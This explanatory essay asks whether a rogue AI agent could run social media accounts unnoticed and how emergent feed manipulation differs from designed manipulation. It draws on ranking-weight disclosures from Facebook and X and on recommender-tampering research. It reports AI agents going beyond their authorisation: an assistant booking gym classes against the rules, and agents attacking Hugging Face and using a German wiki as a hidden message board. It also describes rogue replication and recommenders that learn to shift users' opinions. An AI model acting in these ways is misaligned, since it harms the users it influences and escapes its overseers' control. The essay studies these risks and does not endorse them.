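# Whether a rogue AI agent could operate unnoticed on social media, and how to tell emergent manipulation from design

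## What the question asks and the terms it needs

People have long tried to manipulate which posts social media platforms show their users. In *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) listed astroturfing (faking grassroots support), trolling and impersonation among the usual methods, and blamed inauthentic accounts that pass for human ones for much of the manipulation. People use these methods deliberately, but manipulation can also arise in two ways that nobody intends. The software that ranks posts can favour whatever keeps people reacting, including posts that mislead or enrage them, although nobody at the company asked for that. An AI program that can browse the web and publish posts may also do so in ways that the people who launched it never approved. Users who see the resulting posts usually can't tell which of these sources produced them.

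The first question is whether an AI agent acting outside its instructions could run social media accounts without anyone noticing. The second is what evidence would show whether somebody designed a platform's discussion to be manipulative when it turns out that way. These are mostly questions of fact, but the answers depend on which of several meanings "agent", "rogue", "unnoticed" and "manipulation" are given.

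### Recommender systems, agents and operators

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts a user sees. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, has a broader definition, which Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)* reproduces. It covers any "fully or partially automated system" that suggests information to users or determines its "relative order or prominence". This includes search results and seems to include a feed that simply puts the newest post first. The definition rightly leaves out the system's purpose, because what a company wants from its ranking is a separate matter. Often the company wants engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. A recommender system doesn't need to write anything, because its influence comes from what it shows people and what it leaves out.

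An autonomous agent can do the writing. The term means an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one, though no definition is generally accepted. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that leading companies stress different things. OpenAI speaks of systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, set working criteria instead of choosing among the definitions. A system had to run with little oversight, pursue high-level goals by planning, act on its surroundings rather than only converse, and handle vague instructions across different tasks. In practice, this meant at least three unaided tool calls (requests to other software,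 such as a browser) and write access to a computer. These criteria are not hard to meet, since people can set up their own agent by giving a large language model access to tools and some written instructions, as Tuquero (2026) explains in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*.

The operator is the person or organisation that configures an agent and sets it running. The developer, who built the underlying model or product, is often somebody else. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use "operator" differently, for the most hands-on of five roles that a user can take, with "observer" as the least hands-on. An operator in the usual sense may never look at the agent again after configuring it.

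### What makes an agent rogue

A rogue agent acts outside what its developer and operator authorised. An agent that spreads lies because its operator told it to is not rogue, however much damage it does. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a work on detecting loss of control, makes the same distinction between malicious use, in which a human threat actor uses AI as a tool, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction.

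Working alone doesn't make an agent rogue either. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that needs no help on the road but whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip. Because the owner keeps authority over the car, the paper classes it as delegated and reserves "autonomous" for agents over which nobody retains authority. That is stricter than common usage, but the distinction is a good one whatever the terms. An agent may post unaided for months while staying within its instructions, and a supervised agent may break its instructions within a minute.

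The most extreme case is what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls rogue replication, in which agents copy themselves, secure computing power, evade shutdown and keep running without anyone's authorisation. Most of what the word "rogue" covers is far more modest. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Tuquero that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their original instructions did not explicitly outline. Taken literally, this is too broad, since agents are meant to fill in steps nobody spelled out. But in one case from the same article, a man asked his AI assistant to book a gym class, and it booked classes weeks further ahead than the rules were supposed to allow and knocked another person off the waiting list. He had authorised the goal but surely not that way of reaching it, although he had never forbidden it either. Authorisation has unwritten limits,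 and many disputes about rogue agents will be about where those limits lay.

Calling an agent "rogue" does not imply that it is conscious. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Tuquero that agents go rogue for various reasons, but that sentience is not one of them. One reason he gave is that models learn to follow users' instructions, which can conflict with other things people expect, such as truthfulness. Staufer and colleagues likewise say that words like "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computational processes.

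### Unnoticed by whom

Four groups might notice a rogue agent: users, the platform, the agent's own developer or operator, and outside researchers. Each sees different evidence, so the platform's security team can flag an account that fools all its readers.

Social media users see a name, a picture and some posts, and they may not be told when an AI agent runs the account. For 21 of the 30 agents in their index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the user or third party is dealing with an AI. The index covers general-purpose commercial products, so this figure reflects industry practice and can't be used to estimate how many social media accounts agents run.

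The platform holds records that users never see, such as when and from where an account connects. But only seven of the 30 agents publish the stable technical identifiers that would let a website verify them. A platform can also notice an account and delete it as spam without realizing that an AI agent was running it.

The developer or operator of a rogue agent is not always the first to know what it has done. Tuquero reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, took days to detect an attack in July 2026, and that OpenAI took even longer to realise its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive said afterwards that people who think about cyberattacks think of nation states and hacker groups, not a company like OpenAI. Detection is harder when a business configures an agent on somebody else's platform, because neither party has a full view of what the other contributed.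 Of the 30 indexed agents, 12 offer their users no monitoring of usage beyond, at most, a notice when they hit a limit. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts and found that operators check outputs less critically as an agent proves useful, and lose track of what it has done.

Outside researchers work mostly from public traces, while companies keep many of the most revealing records, such as internal logs. These researchers can still discover an incident before the public does, though long after the developer. According to independent researchers cited by Fortune (2026), agents used a German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. When those researchers stumbled on it in late August, OpenAI had reportedly known for weeks, according to Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board*. Volunteers have since kept finding more sites, according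 to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

Whether an agent could operate unnoticed depends on who would have to miss it, and for how long. It is easy to believe that a fluent text generator could go unnoticed by its readers, but the claim that it could also go unnoticed by the platform and its developer for months needs much more support.

### Four aspects of manipulation

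*Unknowable Manipulators* (2017), an early argument that a feed-curating algorithm can itself manipulate people, took manipulation to mean "deliberately influencing a person's behaviour to benefit some objective". But it is unclear who is deliberating when a formula sorts posts. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues avoid assuming an answer in their definition. They split the concept into incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and examine what goes wrong when a definition includes or omits each one.

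A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward the system receives in training. To identify incentives, researchers draw a causal influence diagram, a chart with arrows from causes to effects, and look for a path that runs from the system's action, through some feature of the person, to the reward. Suppose the reward is a user's total viewing time over a month. A post shown today may alter the user's tastes, and altered tastes affect next week's viewing, so the path exists and the system has an incentive to change tastes. If the reward counted only today's click, the path through next week's viewing would disappear. A system with poor data or too little training may never learn the behaviour it has an incentive for. Some incentives to influence people are welcome. Software that orders maths exercises, for example, would be useless if it had no effect on what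 students believe.

In this scheme, a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This condition is meant to exclude accidents. A system trying random actions might once do something covert, harmful and profitable, but it would be odd to call that manipulation if the behaviour never recurred.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. They argue that a person who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded, while one who knows and does not accept it has been coerced. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, are less sure. They give the strong counterexample of a guilt trip, which can work on somebody who sees perfectly well what is happening. They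 still keep covertness as a useful proxy, which seems right.

People care about harm more than the other aspects, but they also disagree about it more. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action is harmful if the person would have been better off overall without it. Applying this definition requires a baseline for comparison. For a ranked feed, the baseline could be a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's product or no social media at all. People's views also shift without any algorithm, sometimes for the better. Choosing any baseline involves judging which changes in a person are bad, and people will disagree about that on political topics.

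### Why intent is hard to apply to a machine

We infer people's intent from what they say, what they knew and what else they could have done. Scholars have tried to apply this approach to software. Carroll and colleagues describe one proposal, under which a system intends a result if it had other options, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. These conditions sound reasonable but are hard to check. Foresight, for example, depends on the system's model of the world. If a language model has one, it is encoded in billions of numbers, and nobody can simply read it off.

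A different approach looks only at behaviour, by changing the situation so that the action no longer brings a benefit and checking whether the system adapts. This is more practical, but it is too broad. A ranking formula that a company refits every night on fresh clicks would soon stop promoting hostile posts if they stopped attracting clicks. It would pass the test, though few people would say it had been planning anything.

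Lawyers have a third option, which is to take the intent from another source. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists the possible sources as the designer, the product or service, and the user. It also lists a test based on foreseeable effect, as in negligence, which requires no intent. Attributing intent this way gets harder the more independently the system acts. Legal systems also disagree about whether intent is necessary. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that US law requires intent for manipulation of financial markets, while UK law does not.

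Manipulation is designed if a person intended it and built or instructed a system to carry it out. It is emergent if it comes from optimisation or interaction and no person intended it. An agent could therefore work out an elaborate plan to mislead people and the manipulation would still be emergent, provided that no person had intended it. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) makes a parallel division for unlawful acts by groups of AI agents. Its cases of unplanned wrongdoing include pricing algorithms in Germany's petrol market that arrived at collusive prices on their own.

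### Five explanations for one flood of posts

Suppose that over a weekend a platform's feeds fill with hostile posts about a plan to close a town's hospital. This could have at least five causes.

Someone may be directing the accounts, such as a campaign group or a political consultant with a few hundred fake profiles. This explanation would still apply if AI agents wrote the posts, as long as the agents were doing what they were told.

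Someone at the platform may have decided to give heated local disputes more prominence, or to relax the rules on abuse, knowing roughly what would follow.

It may instead be a side effect of ranking. The software has learned a statistical link between anger and engagement, so it ranks angry posts higher without being instructed to. Carroll and colleagues think this plausibly explains part of the spread of angry content, and they note that companies have had to add explicit rules to demote it. In that case, the feed shows hostile posts more often, though people may have written no more of them than usual.

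An agent may also have gone beyond its instructions. Its operator asked it to raise awareness of the hospital's future, but without the operator's approval, it opened extra accounts and began attacking councillors because attacks drew more replies.

The fifth explanation, and the easiest to forget, is that ordinary users may just be angry. Hospital closures do anger people, and anger can surge after bad news without any manipulation. Carroll and colleagues also allow that some of the spread of angry content probably reflects what users want to write and read.

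These explanations can combine. A consultant's fake accounts might post the first fifty messages, the ranking software might promote them because they draw replies, and thousands of real residents might then join in, along with an agent whose operator had only told it to comment on popular topics. No single explanation would then be enough, so the question is how much each contributed and whether the flood would have happened without it.

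They can also change into one another over time. Suppose the ranking effect begins as an accident. An analyst at the company measures it and reports it to a manager, who reads the report and leaves the effect in place, though it could be switched off at tolerable cost. The software hasn't changed, but the company is now choosing the result. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, holds that people can manipulate without being aware of any intent to do so, if they pursue an aim and are reckless about the means. On her view, the company might have been at fault even before the report arrived. Similarly, an operator who discovers that an agent has been attacking councillors and lets it continue has in effect authorised the attacks from then on, even if the developer's rules still forbid them.

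The date when somebody knew can therefore matter as much as anything in the code, but it is hard for outsiders to establish. Platforms keep their ranking systems proprietary, and Carroll and colleagues observe that companies have little reason to give access to researchers whose findings might embarrass them. Outsiders can mostly see only the flood itself, which all five explanations predict. An observation helps to decide between the explanations only if it is more probable under one than under another. Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio.

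## How ranking for engagement promotes content nobody chose to promote

Ranking software could fill a town's feeds with hostile posts about its hospital even if nobody at the company wanted that. People set some parts of the software by hand, while other parts come from records of what users did. Together, these parts can rank hostile posts highly even though none is specifically about hostility.

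A platform has far more posts than anyone could read. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* says that X, formerly Twitter, carries about 400 million posts a day, of which a user reads a few hundred. The company wants to keep people entertained so they stay and see advertisements, but software can't directly measure how entertaining a post will be to a given person. Engineers therefore have the software optimise a measurable substitute, or proxy, which is usually engagement.

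### How a post gets its place in a feed

When a user opens the app, the software gathers candidates, which are recent posts from accounts the user follows plus posts from strangers that match the user's past activity. A model then predicts, for each candidate, how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, mute its author and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that people at the company have set for that action, and adds up the results:

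score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

The ranking system sorts candidate posts by score and shows the ones at the top. It also logs what the user does next, and engineers use these logs to retrain the model to better predict what people respond to. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through X's published code, reports that for each request, X gathers a few thousand candidates, makes about sixty predictions for each one, keeps 50 posts and shows 35. The scoring formula covers only a user's immediate responses, and systems that optimise over weeks or months raise further problems.

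Suppose either of two posts about the hospital could appear at the top of one woman's feed. Post A explains which services will move and where. Post B calls the councillors liars. The model predicts a probability of 0.10 that she will like A and 0.01 that she will comment on it. For B, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.03. If a like and a comment each count for 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A ranks first. If a comment counts for 15 instead, A scores 0.10 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.25 and B scores 0.04 + 15 × 0.03 = 0.49, so B ranks first. B ranks first whenever a comment counts for more than three likes.

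People chose the weight of 15, perhaps with friends' holiday photos in mind, but nobody chose to promote post B. The formula has no term for hostility, and the model doesn't need a concept of it to predict that B will draw comments, because posts worded like B have drawn them before.

A company may give comments a large weight because they are much rarer than likes and would otherwise have almost no influence on the score, so the weight doesn't prove that the company values arguments. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds this reason given in X's own code. X's published settings give a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report to the moderators −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. The popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which is based on these figures, is therefore wrong.

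Under X's settings, B would still outscore A, 0.17 to 0.10. But if the model predicted a one-in-a-thousand chance that the woman would report B, B's score would drop by 0.234, to below zero. So a hostile post scores highest with people who will argue with it or cheer it on but won't report it.

### Facebook's points for comments

In 2018, Facebook adopted weights much like those in the example. According to Metz, who reported on internal documents for CNN Business, users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less in late 2017 than before. That December, the company planned a new ranking metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It gave different point values to different actions, and the score also depended on the relationship between the person posting and the person responding. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), Facebook's head of News Feed, publicly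 presented the change as a way to bring friends and family together and promised to prioritise posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people".

*How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, gives the values for January 2018 as 1 point for a like, 5 for a reshare and 15 to 30 for a comment, depending on its length. A cousin's comment earned these points whether it congratulated somebody on a new baby or called somebody an idiot, so the scoring did not distinguish warm conversations from arguments.

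Emoji reactions had a similar problem. Merril and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017 Facebook's software treated each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. A user who clicked the angry face to object to a post was helping it spread. According to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, Mark Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked. Staff proposed reducing the weight of reactions in 2019, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment. It cut the weight to one and a half likes in 2020.

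Facebook wanted more activity, and it may also have sincerely wanted more conversation between friends, since the same points served both aims. Nothing above suggests that it set out to make people angry. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that a separate team worked on limiting this. Determining what managers knew when they kept the weights is harder and depends on internal documents.

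The effects are also harder to establish than the weights. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report which found that the MSI change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages. But a before-and-after comparison has no control group, and American politics was also changing in 2018. Facebook made a similar point. In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company defended the change and attributed the divisions to older causes.

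### What X has and hasn't published

Outsiders know Facebook's ranking weights only from leaks. X has published much of its ranking code, so it is the best place to check how far code can show whether a platform chose to promote particular content.

Engagement weights are the few numbers that people set for likes, replies and so on, while model weights are the numbers that the prediction model learns. Social Media Today reported that Twitter chose not to publish the model weights or the training data when it first released its code in 2023. Outside programmers soon found engagement weights, however. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, repeats an early reading in which a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered for 75. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation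 Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* describes a later version that halved the reply weight to 13.5. A reply was still worth 27 likes, far above the three that post B needs.

X had changed its system by January 2026, when it published new code. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Elon Musk's promise to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on the changes. X's documentation describes a model based on Grok, the company's language model, that predicts engagement probabilities and combines them in a weighted score. In May, X (2026) added a version of the pipeline that outsiders could run from start to finish.

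X released much more of its code on 13 August 2026. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that the new code is 10 to 15 times the size of the previous release and includes the parameters for weighing different signals. X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers could use them to evade those rules. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous inventory that deserves some caution, also lists as missing the live model's learned weights, the advertising auction and the way X builds each user's history of actions.

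X's published code shows that a reply gets ten times the weight of a like, but the score also depends on how likely the live model thinks a particular user is to reply to a particular post, which nobody outside the company can calculate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* made the general point about the 2023 release that two models with different code but the same training data will usually behave more alike than two with the same code but different data, because the data contain the patterns in what users do. A reader who finds no instruction in the code to promote hostile posts therefore still can't tell whether the feed promotes them.

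It is also unclear whether X runs the code it publishes. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers trained and ran the scoring system before the August release, which shows that the code works but not that X uses it for anyone's feed. In July, Musk promised to invite third parties to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

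The most direct evidence about X's formula comes from Nikita Bier, previously X's head of product, who said that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor", the part of the model that estimates how likely a user is to reply. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as adding that X knew angry replies were having this effect. He said the company responded in July by giving the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Friends' posts presumably replaced strangers' posts that people had been arguing with.

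The published code shows a smaller change than that. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two users follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large, not fifteen. The increase applies only to original posts. The evidence for the claimed drop in ragebait is Bier's own statement. Still, his account closely matches the worked example, since he attributes the unwanted posts to one ordinary term in a sum.

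### How publishers and creators adapt

The ranking formula affects which posts get made as well as their order, because people who depend on a feed for their audience notice what does well and make more of it.

BuzzFeed had built its business on posts that spread widely on Facebook. In 2018 its chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the MSI change in an email that The Wall Street Journal (2021) described. His example was a BuzzFeed list of remarks that, according to its title, nearly every white person is guilty of making. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled to find an audience. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* reports that Peretti's staff felt "pressure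 to make bad content", and that political parties in the EU, Taiwan and India told Facebook's researchers the change had forced them to make their posts more negative.

Peretti and the parties had an interest in blaming Facebook for their own output. Their complaints are still useful evidence, because they objected to a change that rewarded some of their posts, and parties on two continents described the same pressure. Perhaps nobody at Facebook wanted the divisive content, but a party strategist who writes a nastier post because nasty posts reach more people has chosen to produce it. Any manipulation is then partly emergent and partly designed, with different people responsible for each part.

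Publishing the weights speeds this up. After X's August release, Social Media Today relayed a journalist's advice that a share made by copying a post's link is worth about 20 points, or 40 times the value of a like. *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) explained to musicians what native video, "reply loops" and link penalties meant for promoting their work. The points advice repeats the confusion between predicted probabilities and counts of actions, but creators can change what they post even when they misunderstand the formula.

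### What engagement ranking adds to a feed

Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts in any order, so researchers have to separate the effect of ranking from users' own choices. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, later published in PNAS Nexus) did this for Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets in random order, and asked the participant about every tweet.

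The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one. The tweets selected by engagement ranking were more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the other political side (0.24), and they expressed more anger (0.47). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the tweets selected by engagement ranking (−0.17).

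The comparison feed came only from accounts the participants followed, so their choice of whom to follow can't explain these differences. But if people write angrier tweets because the ranking favors them, the chronological feed gets angrier too, and the comparison understates the ranking's full effect. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The study is good evidence about Twitter in early 2023, but it isn't good evidence of how hostile X's feed is now, because X has since moved to another system.

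### What happens when hostile posts move

Milli and colleagues measured reactions to individual tweets, which may fade within minutes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether reordering a feed changes how people feel about their political opponents more generally (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024 preprint, published in Science in 2025). They had 1,256 Americans use X through a browser extension for ten days in the summer of 2024. The extension left the feeds alone for the first three days, then reordered the treatment groups' feeds for a week without X's help.

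A language model scored each political post on eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile attitude, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that expressed at least four of them. In one experiment, with 727 participants, the extension moved flagged posts far down the treatment group's feeds, which cut that group's exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, with 529 participants, it added flagged posts to the treatment group's feeds and raised exposure by 23%.

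Afterwards, everyone rated their warmth towards the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Reducing exposure made people 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group, and increasing it made them 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with roughly three years of change in American polarisation, but two degrees out of a hundred is a small effect, and the 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when they saw fewer of the flagged posts, and more when they saw extra ones, but the researchers found no significant emotional effect after the experiment ended.

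About 74% of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience on X, which suggests that a change in ranking can shift people's attitudes without most of them being aware of it. Because the researchers moved the posts themselves, the experiment does not show that X's own ranking has this effect. Piccardi and colleagues also cite large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in which switching people to a chronological feed did not affect polarisation.

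Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but the posts they flagged drew no more than moderate political ones. This doesn't fit easily with the simple explanation that hostile posts do well because they draw more engagement. Moving the flagged posts in the feed also made no significant difference to reposts, likes, replies or time on the site, although a larger study might have found a small one. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that hostility to the other side was associated with higher engagement on Facebook and Twitter, but that study was correlational. The link between hostility and engagement probably depends on the kind of hostility, the audience and the action counted. If Piccardi and colleagues are right, a platform could demote such posts and lose little engagement.

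### Do users simply get what they want?

A defender of engagement ranking could argue that none of this is manipulation, because the software gives people what they choose. Behavior is arguably better evidence of what people want than survey answers, since it is easy to claim a taste for balanced reporting. Some evidence supports this argument. Twitter's internal experiments found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues found that participants slightly preferred the engagement-ranked selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations.

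The preference reversed for political tweets, however. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants rated the political tweets from the engagement ranking 0.18 standard deviations lower than those from the chronological feed. The reply is therefore weakest for political posts, which are the ones that cause concern.

A plausible reason is that the software counts a reply objecting to a post as interest in it. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to reflect their values, while the posts that X's ranking was more likely to amplify tended to go against them. According to 404 Media's account of the study, likes and reposts mostly went to content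 users found agreeable, and the mismatch came from replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on the ranking. The study used data from autumn 2024 and was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch, but Bier's later remarks also suggest that they did.

People can also want something and wish they didn't. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what participants actually wanted to read with ones based on what they ideally wanted. Participants were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A company that looked only at clicks would have picked the version its users valued less.

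The defender is still right that surveys don't reveal a truer self. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets by whether participants said they wanted to see more like them. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed's, mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed roughly the same. Each person's feed drew on only about twenty tweets, which may have included few civil ones from opponents, so a platform with millions of posts might do better. Stated preferences are also a proxy, and a feed built on them could leave people hearing less from their opponents without anyone having chosen that outcome.

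## How a ranking system can change the users it learns from

Clicks and survey answers measure what a user wants now, but what a feed shows her today may change what she wants next month. If the ranking system then learns from next month's clicks, this creates a feedback loop, in which the system's outputs change the data it later learns from. Some loops are harmless. For example, a music service that introduces a listener to jazz and then plays her more of it has probably helped her. But a system could also learn to change people's tastes because the new tastes produce more clicks, without anyone at the company intending it.

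### Planning two posts ahead

A long-horizon recommender maximises engagement over a whole series of posts, not just the immediate response to one:

value = expected sum of (γ^t × engagement at step t)

Here t counts the posts from 0, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later engagement counts. Engagement at each step depends on the user's state, meaning her tastes, mood and beliefs at that moment. Her state depends on what the system showed her earlier. Engineers usually train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward.

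Suppose a system shows one user two posts and is rewarded only for clicks. Post M is moderate. She clicks it with probability 0.5, and seeing it doesn't change her. Post E is more extreme, and she initially clicks it with probability 0.4. But half the time, seeing E makes her keen on such posts, and from then on she clicks E with probability 0.9.

A one-step optimiser compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows M. It does the same at the second step, for an expected total of 1.00 clicks. A two-step optimiser also counts E's effect on the second step. If the user has become keen, it shows E again, for an expected 0.9 clicks. If she hasn't, it shows M, for an expected 0.5. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the second step is worth 0.7 clicks on average, and starting with E yields an expected total of 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.10. The two-step optimiser therefore shows E first, even though she is less likely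 to click it than M.

The figure of 1.10 assumes that the system can detect whether she has become keen. If it can't, its best second choice is to show E again, for a total of 1.05, which is still above 1.00. The discount factor matters more, since opening with E gives a higher total only if γ is above 0.5. E's advantage grows in a longer series. Over ten posts without discounting, showing E once and then whichever post she is likelier to click gives 6.7 clicks against 5.0, provided her keenness lasts. The objective has no term for changing anybody's tastes, and the change increases the total only because it raises later clicks.

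A one-step system can also benefit from the change, although it has no incentive to cause it. If a friend sends the user item E and she becomes keen, the system will start showing her E, because 0.9 is more than 0.5. In 2021, researchers at Facebook published a model of this kind of loop. They assumed that people drift slightly towards recommendations they already like and away from the rest. Under that assumption, a user's tastes never settle, and even a slight initial preference for one category can lead the system to recommend more and more of it. The effect was stronger when the system picked the top-scoring items with less randomness.

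The drift in that model is an assumption, not a finding about Facebook's users. But the researchers ran one live test, on a large video recommender. They demoted videos with borderline nudity for people who kept seeing a lot of them, and overall engagement rose by 2%. So the loop's recommendations probably weren't the best even for engagement, and the company could weaken the loop without losing engagement.

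### How a one-step system can get the incentive back

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that training a ranking system only on the next click, so that it gets no credit for a post's effect on later clicks, may not stop it from changing its users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future inputs. Suppose engineers judge a news recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because it gets better at predicting or because its readers become easier to predict, either through changes in their tastes or because the less predictable readers leave. For example, a site that runs inflammatory articles might lose its moderate readers, making its recommender more accurate without changing anyone's mind.

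Krueger and colleagues tested whether one-step learners would stay short-sighted by having them play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against their own past choices. Cooperating, which is like opening with item E, lowers a learner's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. A learner that counts only the current round should therefore always defect, even though always cooperating earns more in the long run.

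Ordinary one-step learners almost always defected, but adding population-based training often led them to cooperate. This common method runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings slightly. Each learner still optimised only the current round, but those that happened to cooperate scored higher in later rounds as a result, so the selection step copied them. Larger populations and more frequent selection made cooperation more common.

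One-step Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed even without selection. Krueger and colleagues ran it five times, and in three of the runs it kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. A learner usually repeats its last action, so it tended to be cooperating again when the rewards from earlier cooperation arrived, and its estimates wrongly credited those rewards to the current choice.

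Commercial ranking systems may be vulnerable to both failures, though the experiments did not test ordinary retraining on fresh logs. Companies often try two versions of a system on separate groups of users and keep the one with more engagement. If the trial lasts a month, a version that makes its users keener in the first week gets more engagement from them in the other three. In the two-step example, a version that opens with E because of some quirk would get 1.10 clicks compared with 1.00, so the company would keep it, even though each version optimises only the next click.

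Retraining could have a similar effect if the model misattributes clicks. Suppose it doesn't distinguish keen users from the rest and learns only E's average click rate from the logs. Once more than one in five showings of E go to keen users, that average passes 0.5, and the retrained model starts showing E to everybody. The estimate is wrong for most users at first, but it becomes more accurate as E makes more of them keen.

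Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They built it so that showing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers used the service more or less depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but readers' interests also shifted faster and further. The readership typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, the extra shift appeared only above 60% accuracy, so a weak system may look safe because it isn't yet good enough to exploit its influence on users.

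The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from changes it had caused earlier. This worked well in the simple games but not in the news simulation.

### Recommenders that polarise simulated users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied systems that plan ahead. They define user tampering as a recommender manipulating a user's opinions as part of maximising long-term engagement. Their causal influence diagram of a typical recommender has a path through the user's hidden opinions to later rewards, so a system can learn to tamper.

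To tell whether a given system has learned user tampering, they proposed a stricter test, which compares the system's recommendations with those the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect anyone's preferences. If the two differ in any situation, the system is exploiting user tampering. This is a good definition because it does not require deciding whether software has intentions. But nobody can train a live platform's system under that condition, so the test works only in simulations.

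Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation with five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and three news sources. The strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking one from either of the other two sources. Each article a user was shown from the opposing side made her more likely to click articles from her own. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views made some people more partisan. A Q-learning system then chose 30 articles in a row.

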